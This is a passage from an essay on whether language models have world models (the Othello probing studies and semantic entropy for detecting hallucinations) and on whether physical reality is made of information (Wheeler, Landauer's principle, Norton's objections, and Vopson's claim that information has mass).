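In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours to know which moves are legal.

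In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million such records of randomly played games. The model was given no board or rules, and its 60 "words" were the squares where a player can move. The training loss gives some reason to expect the model to track the board. If eight moves are legal and equally likely, a perfect predictor has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while one that spreads its guesses evenly over all 60 squares has a loss of 5.9 bits.

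The model's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. It had not simply memorised games, as Li and colleagues showed by training another copy without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares for the trained network and 26.2% for a network with random parameters. This shows that training put the information about the board into a form that a small classifier can extract, much as Flint's computer turned footage into a map. Training did not add any information about the board, because the list of moves already determines every square and, by the data-processing inequality, the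 network could not add to it.

A probe might still find something that the network never uses. To check, Li and colleagues altered the activity in the middle of a calculation until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the network finish. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot. Judged against the altered board, the predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors per position in the first set and 0.06 in the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 when the activity was left unchanged. The experiment shows that the rest of the network uses the pattern, and it is the kind of test needed in the dispute over neural codes.

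Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes, which raised the worry that the probes were computing the board state instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of this worry. The simplest kind of probe had got more than 20% of squares wrong when trained to label pieces "black" or "white", but it got fewer than 10% wrong when trained to label them "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. The network had apparently represented the pieces by whose they were, while the researchers had labelled them by colour.

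### Newer evidence

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, objects that a probe's score means little by itself, because simple features of the input may already predict the answer. He compares each score with a floor, the best prediction from those features, and a ceiling, the best prediction from the whole input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 is only a quarter of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 0.9, but 83% of the way from a floor of 0.1 to a ceiling of 0.7. When Garg applied this test to four well-known studies of language models, the input text largely explained some of their results. The Othello result still held, most clearly for "mine" and "yours".

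Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. With enough random games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though the rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard could also map one model's internal states onto another's with up to 99% similarity, without being told which states corresponded. In *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers trained models on games with different rules and found that a probe made for one game could alter the board state in another. The models seem to have reused one representation of the board across games.

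Yuan and Søgaard present their result as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. It shows that different models arrive at the same structure, but two models can match each other without either being connected to a board. Othello's four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, are reflections or rotations of one another. So a person given the records of random games and an unlabelled board with the starting discs in place could label the squares in four ways, and nothing in the records would favour one of them. To settle which is right, someone would have to point to a single square. Bender and Koller are therefore right that form leaves something out, but in this case it is only the 2 bits needed to choose among the four labellings.

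The strongest evidence against internal world models comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a language model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Under Newton's law, which generated the data, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, they got a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different nonsensical formula. A comparison model given the true masses, distances and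 velocities produced Newton's law every time.

They found something similar in Othello. When they retrained models to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. In another test, they gave each board an arbitrary label, trained a model on a few examples, and measured how consistently it treated different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A model already trained on Othello scored 0.703 out of 1 and one with no previous training scored 0.708, so the earlier training gave no advantage.

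This does not contradict Li and colleagues. A network can use a board to predict legal moves without using it for a new task, and it needs only enough of the board to get the moves right, because it is trained only to predict them. The training games matter too. Van Duijn and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Vafa and others, an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of whether its picture of the game was consistent, but one trained on championship games failed. Expert players reach only a small part of the possible positions, just as sensible taxi drivers use only a small part of the possible routes. A model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted turns almost perfectly, but its predictions implied a map full of impossible streets, and its performance collapsed when the researchers added detours.

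*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure with orbits partly to how the model receives its data. A model given a long stretch of past positions learns something like Kepler's account, in which orbits are ellipses, while a model given only the last few learns something closer to Newton's, which is based on forces. Both accounts are accurate for a planet circling a star, so researchers cannot tell from low prediction error alone which one a model has learned.

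For ordinary language, the evidence is mostly about behaviour. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories in which characters move objects, then asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ended up. When people had to write the answer, they were right about 87% of the time for the simplest stories and 65% for the most complex. Models reached human accuracy at 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and two models with around 70 billion were almost always right at every level. The results held when the objects had made-up names, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually go.

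Other tests show that language models still depend on what is common in text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Van Duijn and colleagues note that newer reasoning models do much better, though their accuracy still varies with how probable the answer is. They conclude that language models mostly have world models in the weak sense that researchers can read the state of the world from a model's activity. In their view, language models have coherent world models that apply to new situations only where the training data were rich enough.

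*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adopts a common definition, by which a model contains a world model if its internal states reveal some property of the world and also affect its predictions. Li and colleagues' network meets this definition. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the evidence but argues that the label "world model" does not establish understanding. That is fair, although the experiments do provide part of what is missing. They show that an internal state varies with the board, that the network uses it, and that it can be wrong about a square. A state must be capable of error to have content. A supporter of Millikan's function-based theory might add that training kept the state because it helped prediction. These are much better grounds for attributing content than a measurement of mutual information, but they concern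 a board of 64 squares, and nobody has shown as much for most of what people talk about.

### Putting meaning into the mathematics

Some theorists want to build meaning into information theory from the start. In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) proposes replacing the bit, which has no semantic content, with the token as the "atomic carrier of meaning". He measures the flow of information through a language model with directed information, which adds up how much the inputs so far reduce uncertainty about each new output, given the earlier outputs. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can change when the inputs and outputs are swapped.

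However, the direction runs from earlier to later, which is different from being about something. Dark clouds help to predict rain, but the rain is not about the clouds. The mathematics also does not make tokens meaningful. A language model receives each token as a number in a list, and Bai's quantities would be the same if someone reassigned the numbers among the tokens. Many tokens are fragments of words, and in the Othello model each token is a square. Tokens are units of text, and the claim that they carry meaning needs a further premise. The bit also remains in use, since directed information is measured in bits.

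A more modest proposal has had practical success. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch cases in which a model makes up an answer. A model that is making something up will often give different answers if someone asks again. But it may also word the same answer in several ways, so the entropy of the wording is a poor guide. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose a model answers "When was the Battle of Hastings?" ten times:

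| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "1066" | 4 | 1066 |
| "In 1066" | 2 | 1066 |
| "It was fought in 1066" | 2 | 1066 |
| "1067" | 1 | 1067 |
| "In 1067" | 1 | 1067 |

The five wordings have an entropy of 2.12 bits. The two groups, with eight answers and two, have an entropy of

0.8 × log₂ (1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂ (1/0.2) = 0.72 bits.

The other 1.4 bits were only about wording. If the ten answers had instead named five different years twice each, the semantic entropy would have been log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, a good reason to distrust them. (This is the simple version, which counts answers. Another version weights them by the probabilities that the model gave them.)

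The formula is Shannon's, and the grouping depends on meaning. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and they use a language model to judge this. Its judgments affect the result. If both instances of "It was fought in 1066" were replaced by "In the eleventh century", they would form a separate group, since "1066" implies "the eleventh century" but not the reverse. The entropy would rise to 1.37 bits, although the vaguer answer is also correct. Like the sorting of "sofa" with "couch", the grouping needs a judge that already understands the language, and because the method relies on this openly, it involves no equivocation.

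Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect an error that a model makes consistently, because a model that always answers "1067" has a semantic entropy of zero. Sampling many answers is also slow, but later in 2024 Kossen and colleagues showed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that a simple probe could estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the method works less well for the longer answers of newer models, because it treats two answers as either the same or different and ignores how similar they are.

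### Competence and understanding

Bai argues that next-token prediction is ultimately statistical inference and not genuine logical reasoning. Yet systems that start from it now do original mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

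A proof is valid or invalid regardless of what produced it or how, so the disproof shows that a language model can produce new reasoning that meets the strictest standard people have. People who expected these models to fail as soon as a problem went beyond their training text were wrong. The disproof does not show that training on prediction alone was enough, since developers also train such models in other ways after that first stage.

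Whether a new proof shows understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding a concept means being able to use it correctly in new and difficult cases, the proof is about the best evidence possible. The octopus argument is also weakest in mathematics, because nobody has ever seen a point without size. Mathematicians learn what a point is largely from how it relates to lines and distances, as Piantadosi and Hill's account would suggest. If understanding requires experience, as Lerchner holds for all concepts, the proof is not evidence for or against it.

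Coconuts differ from points because knowing what a coconut is includes being able to recognise one. Models that process images can recognise coconuts, and models that act can also find out what happens when they delete a file or run a faulty program. Such experience would plausibly make their internal representations more coherent, but van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested this.

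## Whether physical reality is made of information

A chatbot's tokens and a neuron's spikes are patterns in physical things. Some physicists hold that the dependence also runs the other way, and that physical things come from information. It is easy to confuse three claims here, which differ greatly in strength:

- Information has physical carriers: every message that anyone stores or sends is in ink, voltages, molecules or some other medium.
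- Physics limits information: the laws of nature restrict how much of it anyone can store, copy or erase, and at what cost.
- The world consists of information: particles, fields and even space and time come from it.

The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer's slogan "Information is physical" covers at most the claims about carriers and limits. Even if all information is in physical things, not all physical things have to be information, just as not every book is a novel even though every novel is a book.

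### It from bit

The best-known version of the claim that the world consists of information comes from John Wheeler's *Information, Physics, Quantum* (1989), which sums it up as "it from bit". Wheeler meant that every "it" (every particle, every field of force and even spacetime) gets its function, meaning and existence from the answers that measuring equipment gives to yes-or-no questions.

Wheeler drew this idea from quantum physics. In a given second, a light detector either clicks or does not. If it clicks, we say that a photon, a particle of light, caused it. Wheeler thought that talk of the photon existing on its way to the detector was just "a blown-up version of the raw fact, a count". He supported this with the example of light from a distant quasar, which can pass to the left or right of a galaxy on its way to Earth. An astronomer can set up the telescope tonight to register a photon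 either as having passed on one particular side or as having taken both routes. The light passed the galaxy billions of years ago, but Wheeler held that we cannot say which way it went until the equipment is in place.

Another example is the Aharonov–Bohm experiment, in which electrons pass through two slits on either side of a magnetic field and arrive in bands. Turning on the field shifts the bands, even though the electrons never touch it. A magnetic flux of about 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers shifts them by one band. The counters that detect the electrons register only whether one has arrived, so Wheeler concluded that the field strength rests on a statistical pattern of yeses and noes. He conceded that the shift also depends on the electron's charge, so the detections alone do not determine the flux.

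His third example is the black hole. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found that a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. The entropy comes to one bit for every 2.77 Planck areas, where a Planck area is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. A black hole with the mass of the Sun therefore has about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits. Wheeler says it would take that many binary digits to specify which of the possible arrangements of matter formed it.

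"Bit" does not mean the same thing in all these examples. A click is a yes-or-no answer, but if a detector clicks in only one second out of a thousand, the answer carries about 0.01 bits on average, not 1. The bits of a black hole count what nobody outside can ever find out, rather than answers from equipment, so they fit badly with the claim that things exist because of answers to questions. Needing many bits to describe something also doesn't mean that it consists of them. A shuffled pack of cards is made of card, even though specifying its order takes 226 bits.

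Wheeler also called the bit a unit "in the establishment of meaning", which is not what Shannon meant by it. He knew he had not settled on a definition and wrote that physicists should "celebrate the absence of a clean clear definition", because he thought concepts and theories develop together. That is reasonable advice for starting a research programme, but without a definition, the success of Shannon's theory cannot count as evidence for Wheeler's.

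In the discussion after the paper, the physicist N. G. van Kampen asked whether Wheeler meant that the observer influences the object. Wheeler replied that the observer does not influence the past but, by choosing the question, decides which feature of the object "he shall have the right to make a clear statement" about. This claim is much more modest than "it from bit". It limits what an observer can say about the photon, and many physicists could accept it without believing that the photon's existence depends on the answer.

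### Information for whom?

John Horgan, who had interviewed Wheeler, objected in *Why information can't be the basis of reality* (Scientific American, 2011) that information makes no sense without a conscious observer to be informed, a view Searle also held. Horgan added that matter can clearly exist without minds, but nobody has seen a mind without matter.

The usual reply is that physicists use "information" differently, to mean that a system is in one of several distinguishable states. *Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold 2020) defines two states of a non-quantum device as distinguishable if their probability distributions do not overlap, so that no exact physical condition of the device could belong to both. The two directions of a magnetised spot on a hard drive meet this definition whether or not anyone reads the disk.

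This reply works for the physics of computers, but Wheeler can't use it. Distinguishable states are states of something, such as a spot on a disk, so that thing has to exist before there can be any information. In *The universe is not made of information*, the physicist Gregg Jaeger similarly argues against Wheeler that observers get all their information from the properties of existing objects, even if those properties were indeterminate before the measurement.

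Wheeler had asked "whose information?" himself. His answer was a loop in which physics gives rise to observers, observers to information, and information to physics. He did not want to restrict observers to humans, and suggested that "who" might one day have to cover computers. He also counted all future observers. He estimated that the universe needs about 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits, far more than observers have obtained so far, and wrote that the answers observers obtain over all time must add up to that number. He thought this prediction exposed his idea to refutation more clearly than any other. But nobody can count the measurements of the next fifty billion years, so it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

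Horgan is right that Wheeler's universe needs observers, as Wheeler himself accepted. This refutes Wheeler's view unless later observers can help to bring about a universe that existed before them, and his experiments do not show that they can.

### A word that names no stuff

Christopher Timpson thinks that much of the mystery about information comes from grammar. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* (Timpson 2006) defines information in the technical sense as what a source produces that the receiver must be able to reproduce if the transmission is to succeed. Suppose a source produces the string 0110100 once in ink and once as a series of voltages. There are two physical strings, which philosophers call tokens, but only one type, the pattern they share. To say what the source sent, we name the pattern, not the ink or the voltages. A piece of information is therefore a type,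 which has no weight or location, though its tokens do.

In quantum teleportation, Alice has a particle in a quantum state that she may not know. She and Bob also share a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that has no counterpart in classical physics. Alice makes a measurement and sends Bob the result as two ordinary bits. Bob uses the bits to choose one of several operations, which leaves his particle in the state that Alice's particle had. Describing that state exactly could take unlimited information, yet Alice sent only two bits, so physicists have tried to explain how the rest reached Bob. Roger Penrose and Richard Jozsa suggested that the information travelled back in time to when the entangled pair formed, then forward to Bob. David Deutsch and Patrick Hayden argued that it was hidden in the two bits.

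Timpson replies that these physicists are looking for the route of a thing that does not exist. Once we have described the physical processes that put Bob's particle into the right state, he argues, no question remains about how the information travelled. He writes that we should not picture transmission on the model of "transporting potatoes, or butter, say, or piping water".

None of this makes quantum information unreal. *The Grammar of Teleportation* points out that "beauty" is an abstract noun too, but nobody concludes that there is no beauty in the world. Quantum theory also limits what can be done with information. For example, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. To copy any photon, a machine would have to turn one horizontally polarised photon into two, and do the same with vertically polarised photons. A diagonally polarised photon is an equal combination, or superposition,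 of horizontal and vertical. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine would act on each part separately, producing an equal superposition of "both horizontal" and "both vertical". Testing whether each photon was horizontal or vertical would then always give the same result for both. The results for two diagonal photons would differ half of the time, so the machine would not have copied the diagonal photon.

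Another limit is the Holevo bound. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a two-state switch, has infinitely many possible states, but no measurement can extract more than one bit from it.

Timpson argues that these discoveries don't support Wheeler's view of what the world is made of. If pieces of information are types, a world that contains them also needs tokens, and the tokens will be material unless one already has some other reason to believe that nothing is material. This removes a supposed argument for Wheeler's view but doesn't refute the view itself. Someone could still hold, somewhat as Floridi does, that reality is structure at every level, but they would need to argue for this directly, since quantum information theory is equally compatible with ordinary matter.

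Information could still be a basic physical quantity, even though the word is an abstract noun. "Energy" is also an abstract noun that names no stuff, as Timpson observes in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, but energy is a basic physical quantity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, goes further in a conversation with James Manyika and conjectures that information is more fundamental than matter and energy (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). He thinks evidence that ordinary computers can learn or simulate most natural systems would support this idea. His company's program AlphaFold already predicts a protein's shape from among some 10³⁰⁰ possibilities.

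AlphaFold's success is strong evidence that proteins have regularities that a neural network can learn. But a program can also predict where a cannonball will land, and this doesn't mean the cannonball is made of information. Energy has its place in physics because it is conserved and because heat, motion and mass convert into it at fixed rates. To give information a similar place, we would want a law that connects bits with other physical quantities, and the best candidate comes from the physics of heat.

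### The cost of erasing a bit

According to the second law of thermodynamics, no machine can run in a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from its surroundings into work. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon that gets around this law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to an engine with one molecule:

1. A single molecule moves about in a box at temperature T.
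2. The demon slides a partition into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half.
3. The demon finds out which half.
4. The demon lets the molecule push the partition, like a piston, into the empty half and so lift a weight.
5. The molecule again has the whole box, and the demon starts over.

The molecule's average pressure in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work as its volume doubles gives

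work = kT ln 2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The molecule draws the same amount of heat from its surroundings, so the engine seems to turn heat entirely into work and to lower the total entropy by k ln 2, or 0.69k, in each cycle.

Readers usually take Szilard to have said that the demon must dissipate energy when it learns which half the molecule is in, which is one bit. Landauer's work in 1961 led instead to the view that the demon dissipates the energy when it erases its record of the result. The demon must reset "left" or "right" to blank before it can use its memory again. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit in this way releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average, and this minimum equals the energy the engine gained. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's minimum energy for acquiring a bit is consistent with this, because a demon with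 a blank memory can acquire the bit first and release the heat when it clears the memory.

The reason is that resetting merges two states into one. By Liouville's theorem, which Yudkowsky used for his glass of water, the total volume of a closed system's possible states never shrinks. If the memory ends up with half as many possibilities, its surroundings must end up with more, usually by becoming warmer. A demon that already knew the memory held "left" could move it to blank without releasing heat. But Jordan and Manikandan (2019) argue in *Some Like It Hot* that the demon's knowledge would be a second copy of the bit in another memory, and something would still have to erase that copy.

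The minimum energy needed to erase information is tiny, about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for a gigabyte at room temperature. Jordan and Manikandan estimate that silicon devices use about a thousand times the minimum. Physicists have nevertheless tested the principle, in an experiment with a glass bead in water that Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). The bead was 2 micrometres across, according to *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020). A laser that switched rapidly between two points held it in one of two neighbouring traps, which represented 0 and 1. The bead was equally likely to start in either trap. To erase the bit, the experimenters weakened the barrier between the traps and pushed the bead towards the same trap regardless of where it had started. The more slowly they did this, the less heat the bead gave off, and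 the average levelled off at kT ln 2.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the limit by measuring work instead of heat. Erasing the bit took less than kT ln 2 of work in some cycles, which is consistent with the principle because the limit applies to the average over many cycles.

### Norton's case against a deep link

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, believes that all this reveals nothing fundamental about information. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, starts with the formulas. The thermodynamic entropy of a system at equilibrium is

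S = −k Σ p ln p,

which, apart from the constant and the choice of logarithm, is Shannon's formula. Norton replies that the formula measures how spread out any set of probabilities is. Means and variances also turn up in many sciences without connecting their subjects.

He also argues that the probabilities are of different kinds. A gas molecule roams around its box, and a probability of 1/2 that it is on the left means that it spends half its time there. This roaming makes it press on the walls like a gas. A molecule that stores a 0 or a 1 has to stay on its own side of the partition, or the memory fails, so a probability of 1/2 measures only someone's ignorance of which side it is on.

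This matters when the odds are uneven. Suppose a memory with two equal compartments contains a 0 nine times in ten. Like the biased coin, it has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so by the information formula, erasing it should create 0.47 × k ln 2, or about 0.33k, of thermodynamic entropy. But the usual procedure begins by removing the partition, which lets the molecule move between the compartments and creates 0.69k whatever the odds were. Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, says that nobody has offered a procedure for such a memory that creates less entropy.

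Myrvold's analysis of a box with unequal compartments suggests an answer, however. If the left compartment takes up nine-tenths of the box, removing the partition creates only 0.11k of entropy when the molecule is on the left and 2.3k when it is on the right. If the molecule has a nine-in-ten chance of being on the left, the average is 0.33k, which matches the formula. Someone who knew the odds could slide the partition slowly from the middle to this position before removing it. The answer works only if sliding the partition slowly enough wastes almost nothing, which Norton denies in his most important objection.

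That objection concerns thermal fluctuations, the random jostling of anything as small as a molecule. In Szilard's engine, the molecule is supposed to take in 0.69kT of heat as it expands. But its energy averages 1.5kT and typically varies by about 1.2kT either way, so the random exchanges with its surroundings are larger than the effect the demon wants. Every other small part jostles as well. To make a step finish and not run backwards, something must drive it, and driving it creates entropy:

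ΔS = k ln (W_fin / W_init),

where W_fin is the probability of finding the step finished and W_init the probability that it has slipped back to the start. For odds of 20 to 1, the cost is k ln 20, or about 3k. This is more than four times the k ln 2 at issue, and it is the cost of only one step. An engine with five such steps would create about 15k and still complete all of them only 78% of the time. Spending just k ln 2 on a step would give odds of 2 to 1.

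Norton concludes that fluctuations are enough to defeat the demon, without considering its memory. Marian Smoluchowski had shown this before Szilard, using a trapdoor meant to let fast molecules through in one direction only. The trapdoor has no memory to erase, and it fails because a door light enough for a molecule to open also flaps by itself and lets molecules through both ways. Liouville's theorem rules out every such device, and Norton thinks that redescribing the proof in terms of information adds nothing.

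### The defenders' answers

Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett accepts part of this. His *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011) discusses a dilemma that Norton and John Earman had posed in the 1990s. If the demon obeys the second law, no principle about information is needed to stop it, and if it does not, no such principle will. Bennett agrees that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argues that it is still useful because it identifies which steps must use up energy. Distinguished physicists had believed that every measurement or copying step must use up about kT of energy. According to Bennett, only steps that discard information have an unavoidable minimum, and a computer that discards nothing could in principle run on as little energy as one likes, if it ran slowly enough. Norton answers that the earlier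 physicists were right, because every step has to overcome fluctuations.

Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005) also assume the second law and derive Landauer's principle from it in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*. They connect a memory to a box containing one molecule. Inserting a partition traps the molecule on one side, the memory records which side, and the one-molecule gas expands and does work. Resetting the memory then returns everything to its initial state. If the reset took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, repeating the cycle would turn heat into work without limit, which the second law forbids.

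This proof partly answers the objection about two kinds of probability. The memory stays in one state, but its even odds come from a molecule that moved freely until the partition trapped it. The argument is about heat and work, so it doesn't depend on ignorance being a kind of entropy. It does depend on the assumption that the other steps can waste as little as one likes. Norton attacked that assumption in 2011, and Ladyman and Robertson defended the proof in *Landauer Defended* (2013).

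Myrvold gives the fullest answer on fluctuations. He replaces the piston with an electric field that pushes a charged molecule to one side. On any single run, the heat may be far from its average, but if the field changes slowly enough, the average comes as close as one likes to the ideal value. Myrvold argues that this holds even if the field itself fluctuates, provided that its fluctuations do not depend on where the molecule is. He also proves a version of Landauer's principle that does not assume perfectly efficient steps. If one procedure resets both 0 and 1, and it wastes entropy δ₀ in one case and δ₁ in the other, then

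e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

Both can equal k ln 2, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. A procedure that wastes only 0.1k on resetting a 0 must waste at least 2.35k on resetting a 1. Myrvold concedes that if Norton were right about how large the other losses are, this limit would make no practical difference.

Part of the disagreement is about what to include in the calculation. Myrvold counts only the work that the field does on the molecule and leaves out the field's source. Norton includes the devices that control the field, which fluctuate too. The bead experiment used the same boundary as Myrvold, since it measured the heat from the bead and not the electricity that ran the laser. Within that boundary, the experiment supports the defenders, because the bead was jostled constantly and its average heat still came down to kT ln 2. It does not show that a complete machine, including its controls, could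 come anywhere near that figure.

Even if the principle's defenders are entirely right, they have established only that physics limits information. The principle concerns the energy needed for an operation on a physical memory, which depends on the temperature. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, whereas a kilogram of mass corresponds to the same amount of energy at any temperature. So the principle does not show that information is a counterpart of mass or energy, let alone that each stored bit has its own mass, as the physicist Melvin Vopson proposes.

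Timpson sees more promise in using ideas about information to find out why quantum theory has the form it does. Wheeler had the same hope for the work of William Wootters, who studied how easily an observer can tell two sets of probabilities apart. Coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, for example, are harder to tell apart than coins that land heads 89% and 99% of the time. The natural measure of this difference is an angle calculated from the square roots of the probabilities, and quantum theory also uses quantities whose squares give probabilities. The first item on Wheeler's agenda was to work out what else was needed to derive the whole theory. A complete derivation would be a major discovery about quantum theory, but it would not show that the world is made of answers. Similarly, Einstein derived special relativity partly from a principle about the speed of light, but this does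 not imply that clocks and rulers are made of light.

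## When an information theory counts as pseudoscience

Wheeler's view that the world is made of answers to yes-or-no questions may be impossible to test, but that doesn't make it pseudoscience. Much of philosophy is untestable, and many good scientific theories have turned out to be false. Whether the label fits depends on what a theory's supporters claim for it and on how they respond when evidence goes against them.

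### Popper and Hansson

The best-known criterion is Karl Popper's, that a statement is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) explains that Popper came to treat falsifiability as purely logical, so the observation only has to be possible in principle.

On its own, this criterion is too permissive. Astrologers make falsifiable predictions, which researchers have tested and found false. Popper replied that a doctrine stops being scientific when its supporters refuse to accept a refutation. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, preferred to judge a series of theories over time, which he called a research programme. In his view, a programme is progressing if its new theories make surprising predictions that turn out to be right, and degenerating if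 its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a claim pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters try to make it look scientific. He illustrates the second condition with a biochemist who studies a muscle protein. He counts her work as bad science if she misreads one experiment or is careless on many unrelated subjects, but as pseudoscience if she does one careless experiment after another and always finds support for the same theory, which her colleagues reject.

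A false theory can therefore be good science. Donald Laming's 1968 explanation of reaction times was wrong, but he tested it and gave it up. A metaphysical theory need not be pseudoscience either, as long as nobody presents it as an experimental result. Chalmers's speculation that information has an experiential aspect is a theory of this kind. Popper said that metaphysical statements could be "far from meaningless".

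The word "pseudoscience" is always an insult, but it marks a real difference in how people respond to criticism. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will usually listen to colleagues who point out the error, while a typical creationist avoids the strongest counterarguments. Some philosophers would drop the word and just call the claims wrong, but that would lose this distinction.

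### The mass of a stored bit

Melvin Vopson, a physicist at the University of Portsmouth, proposed in 2019 that a stored bit has mass. The calculation in Vopson (2020), *The Information Catastrophe*, begins with Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, kT ln 2, which is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Dividing by the square of the speed of light, as in Einstein's E = mc², gives the mass:

m = kT ln 2 / c² = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ / (9 × 10¹⁶) = 3.19 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms.

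Vopson estimated that the world was producing about 7.3 × 10²¹ bits a year, which together would weigh about as much as one bacterium. If production grew by 50% a year, half of the Earth's mass would be information by 2245.

The arithmetic is correct, but kT ln 2 is the energy that someone must use to erase a bit, and the mass formula assumes that the bit contains this energy even when nobody is erasing it. Vopson argues that, because energy is conserved, creating a bit must take as much energy as erasing it gives off. But the work done to erase the bit already accounts for that energy. In the glass bead experiment, the heat came from the work of pushing the bead into one trap. Similarly, when someone rubs out a pencil mark, the heat in the paper comes from the work of their arm, not from the mark.

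He also argues that a bit needs the extra mass to keep its data without using energy. But a coin lying heads up keeps its bit for years because nothing turns it over. Vopson and Lepadatu (2022), in *Second law of information dynamics*, argue more briefly that if mass is equivalent to energy, and energy to information, then all three are equivalent. Landauer's principle doesn't establish that energy is equivalent to information.

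The proposal also has odd consequences. A bit's mass would depend on temperature, as Landauer's minimum does. If a disk holds two copies of a file, a computer could in principle use one copy to reset the other without paying Landauer's minimum, so it is unclear whether the pair should weigh as much as two files or one. Relativity implies that a charged memory cell weighs very slightly more than an uncharged one, because it has more energy. But the difference depends on the charge, and the uncharged cell also stores a bit.

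Burgin and Mikkilineni (2022), in *Is Information Physical and Does It Have Mass?*, object that mass belongs to whatever represents the information. The same bit can be a mark on paper, the state of a circuit or a pulse of current, and these have different masses. They suggest reading Vopson's formula as the mass of a bit's physical representation. That can't be right, since a mark on paper weighs far more than the 3.19 × 10⁻³⁸ kilograms the formula gives. Vopson could answer that he means a mass added to the carrier's, which would be the same for paper and circuits. The objection works against calling information a kind of matter, but it doesn't rule out this extra mass.

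Burgin and Mikkilineni's own theory places information in an ideal world of structures, which they equate with Plato's world of Forms. A reader can reject this theory and still see the gap in Vopson's argument. The Occasional Informationist's *The weight of information* mentions a 2024 paper by Didier Lairez that reaches the same conclusion about mass using thermodynamics.

### A testable prediction

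Despite these problems, the claim is testable. The obvious experiment would be to weigh a disk before and after erasing it, but the difference may be too small to measure yet, according to the American Institute of Physics's summary of the 2019 paper. In the paper, Vopson also suggested that information might be the missing dark matter.

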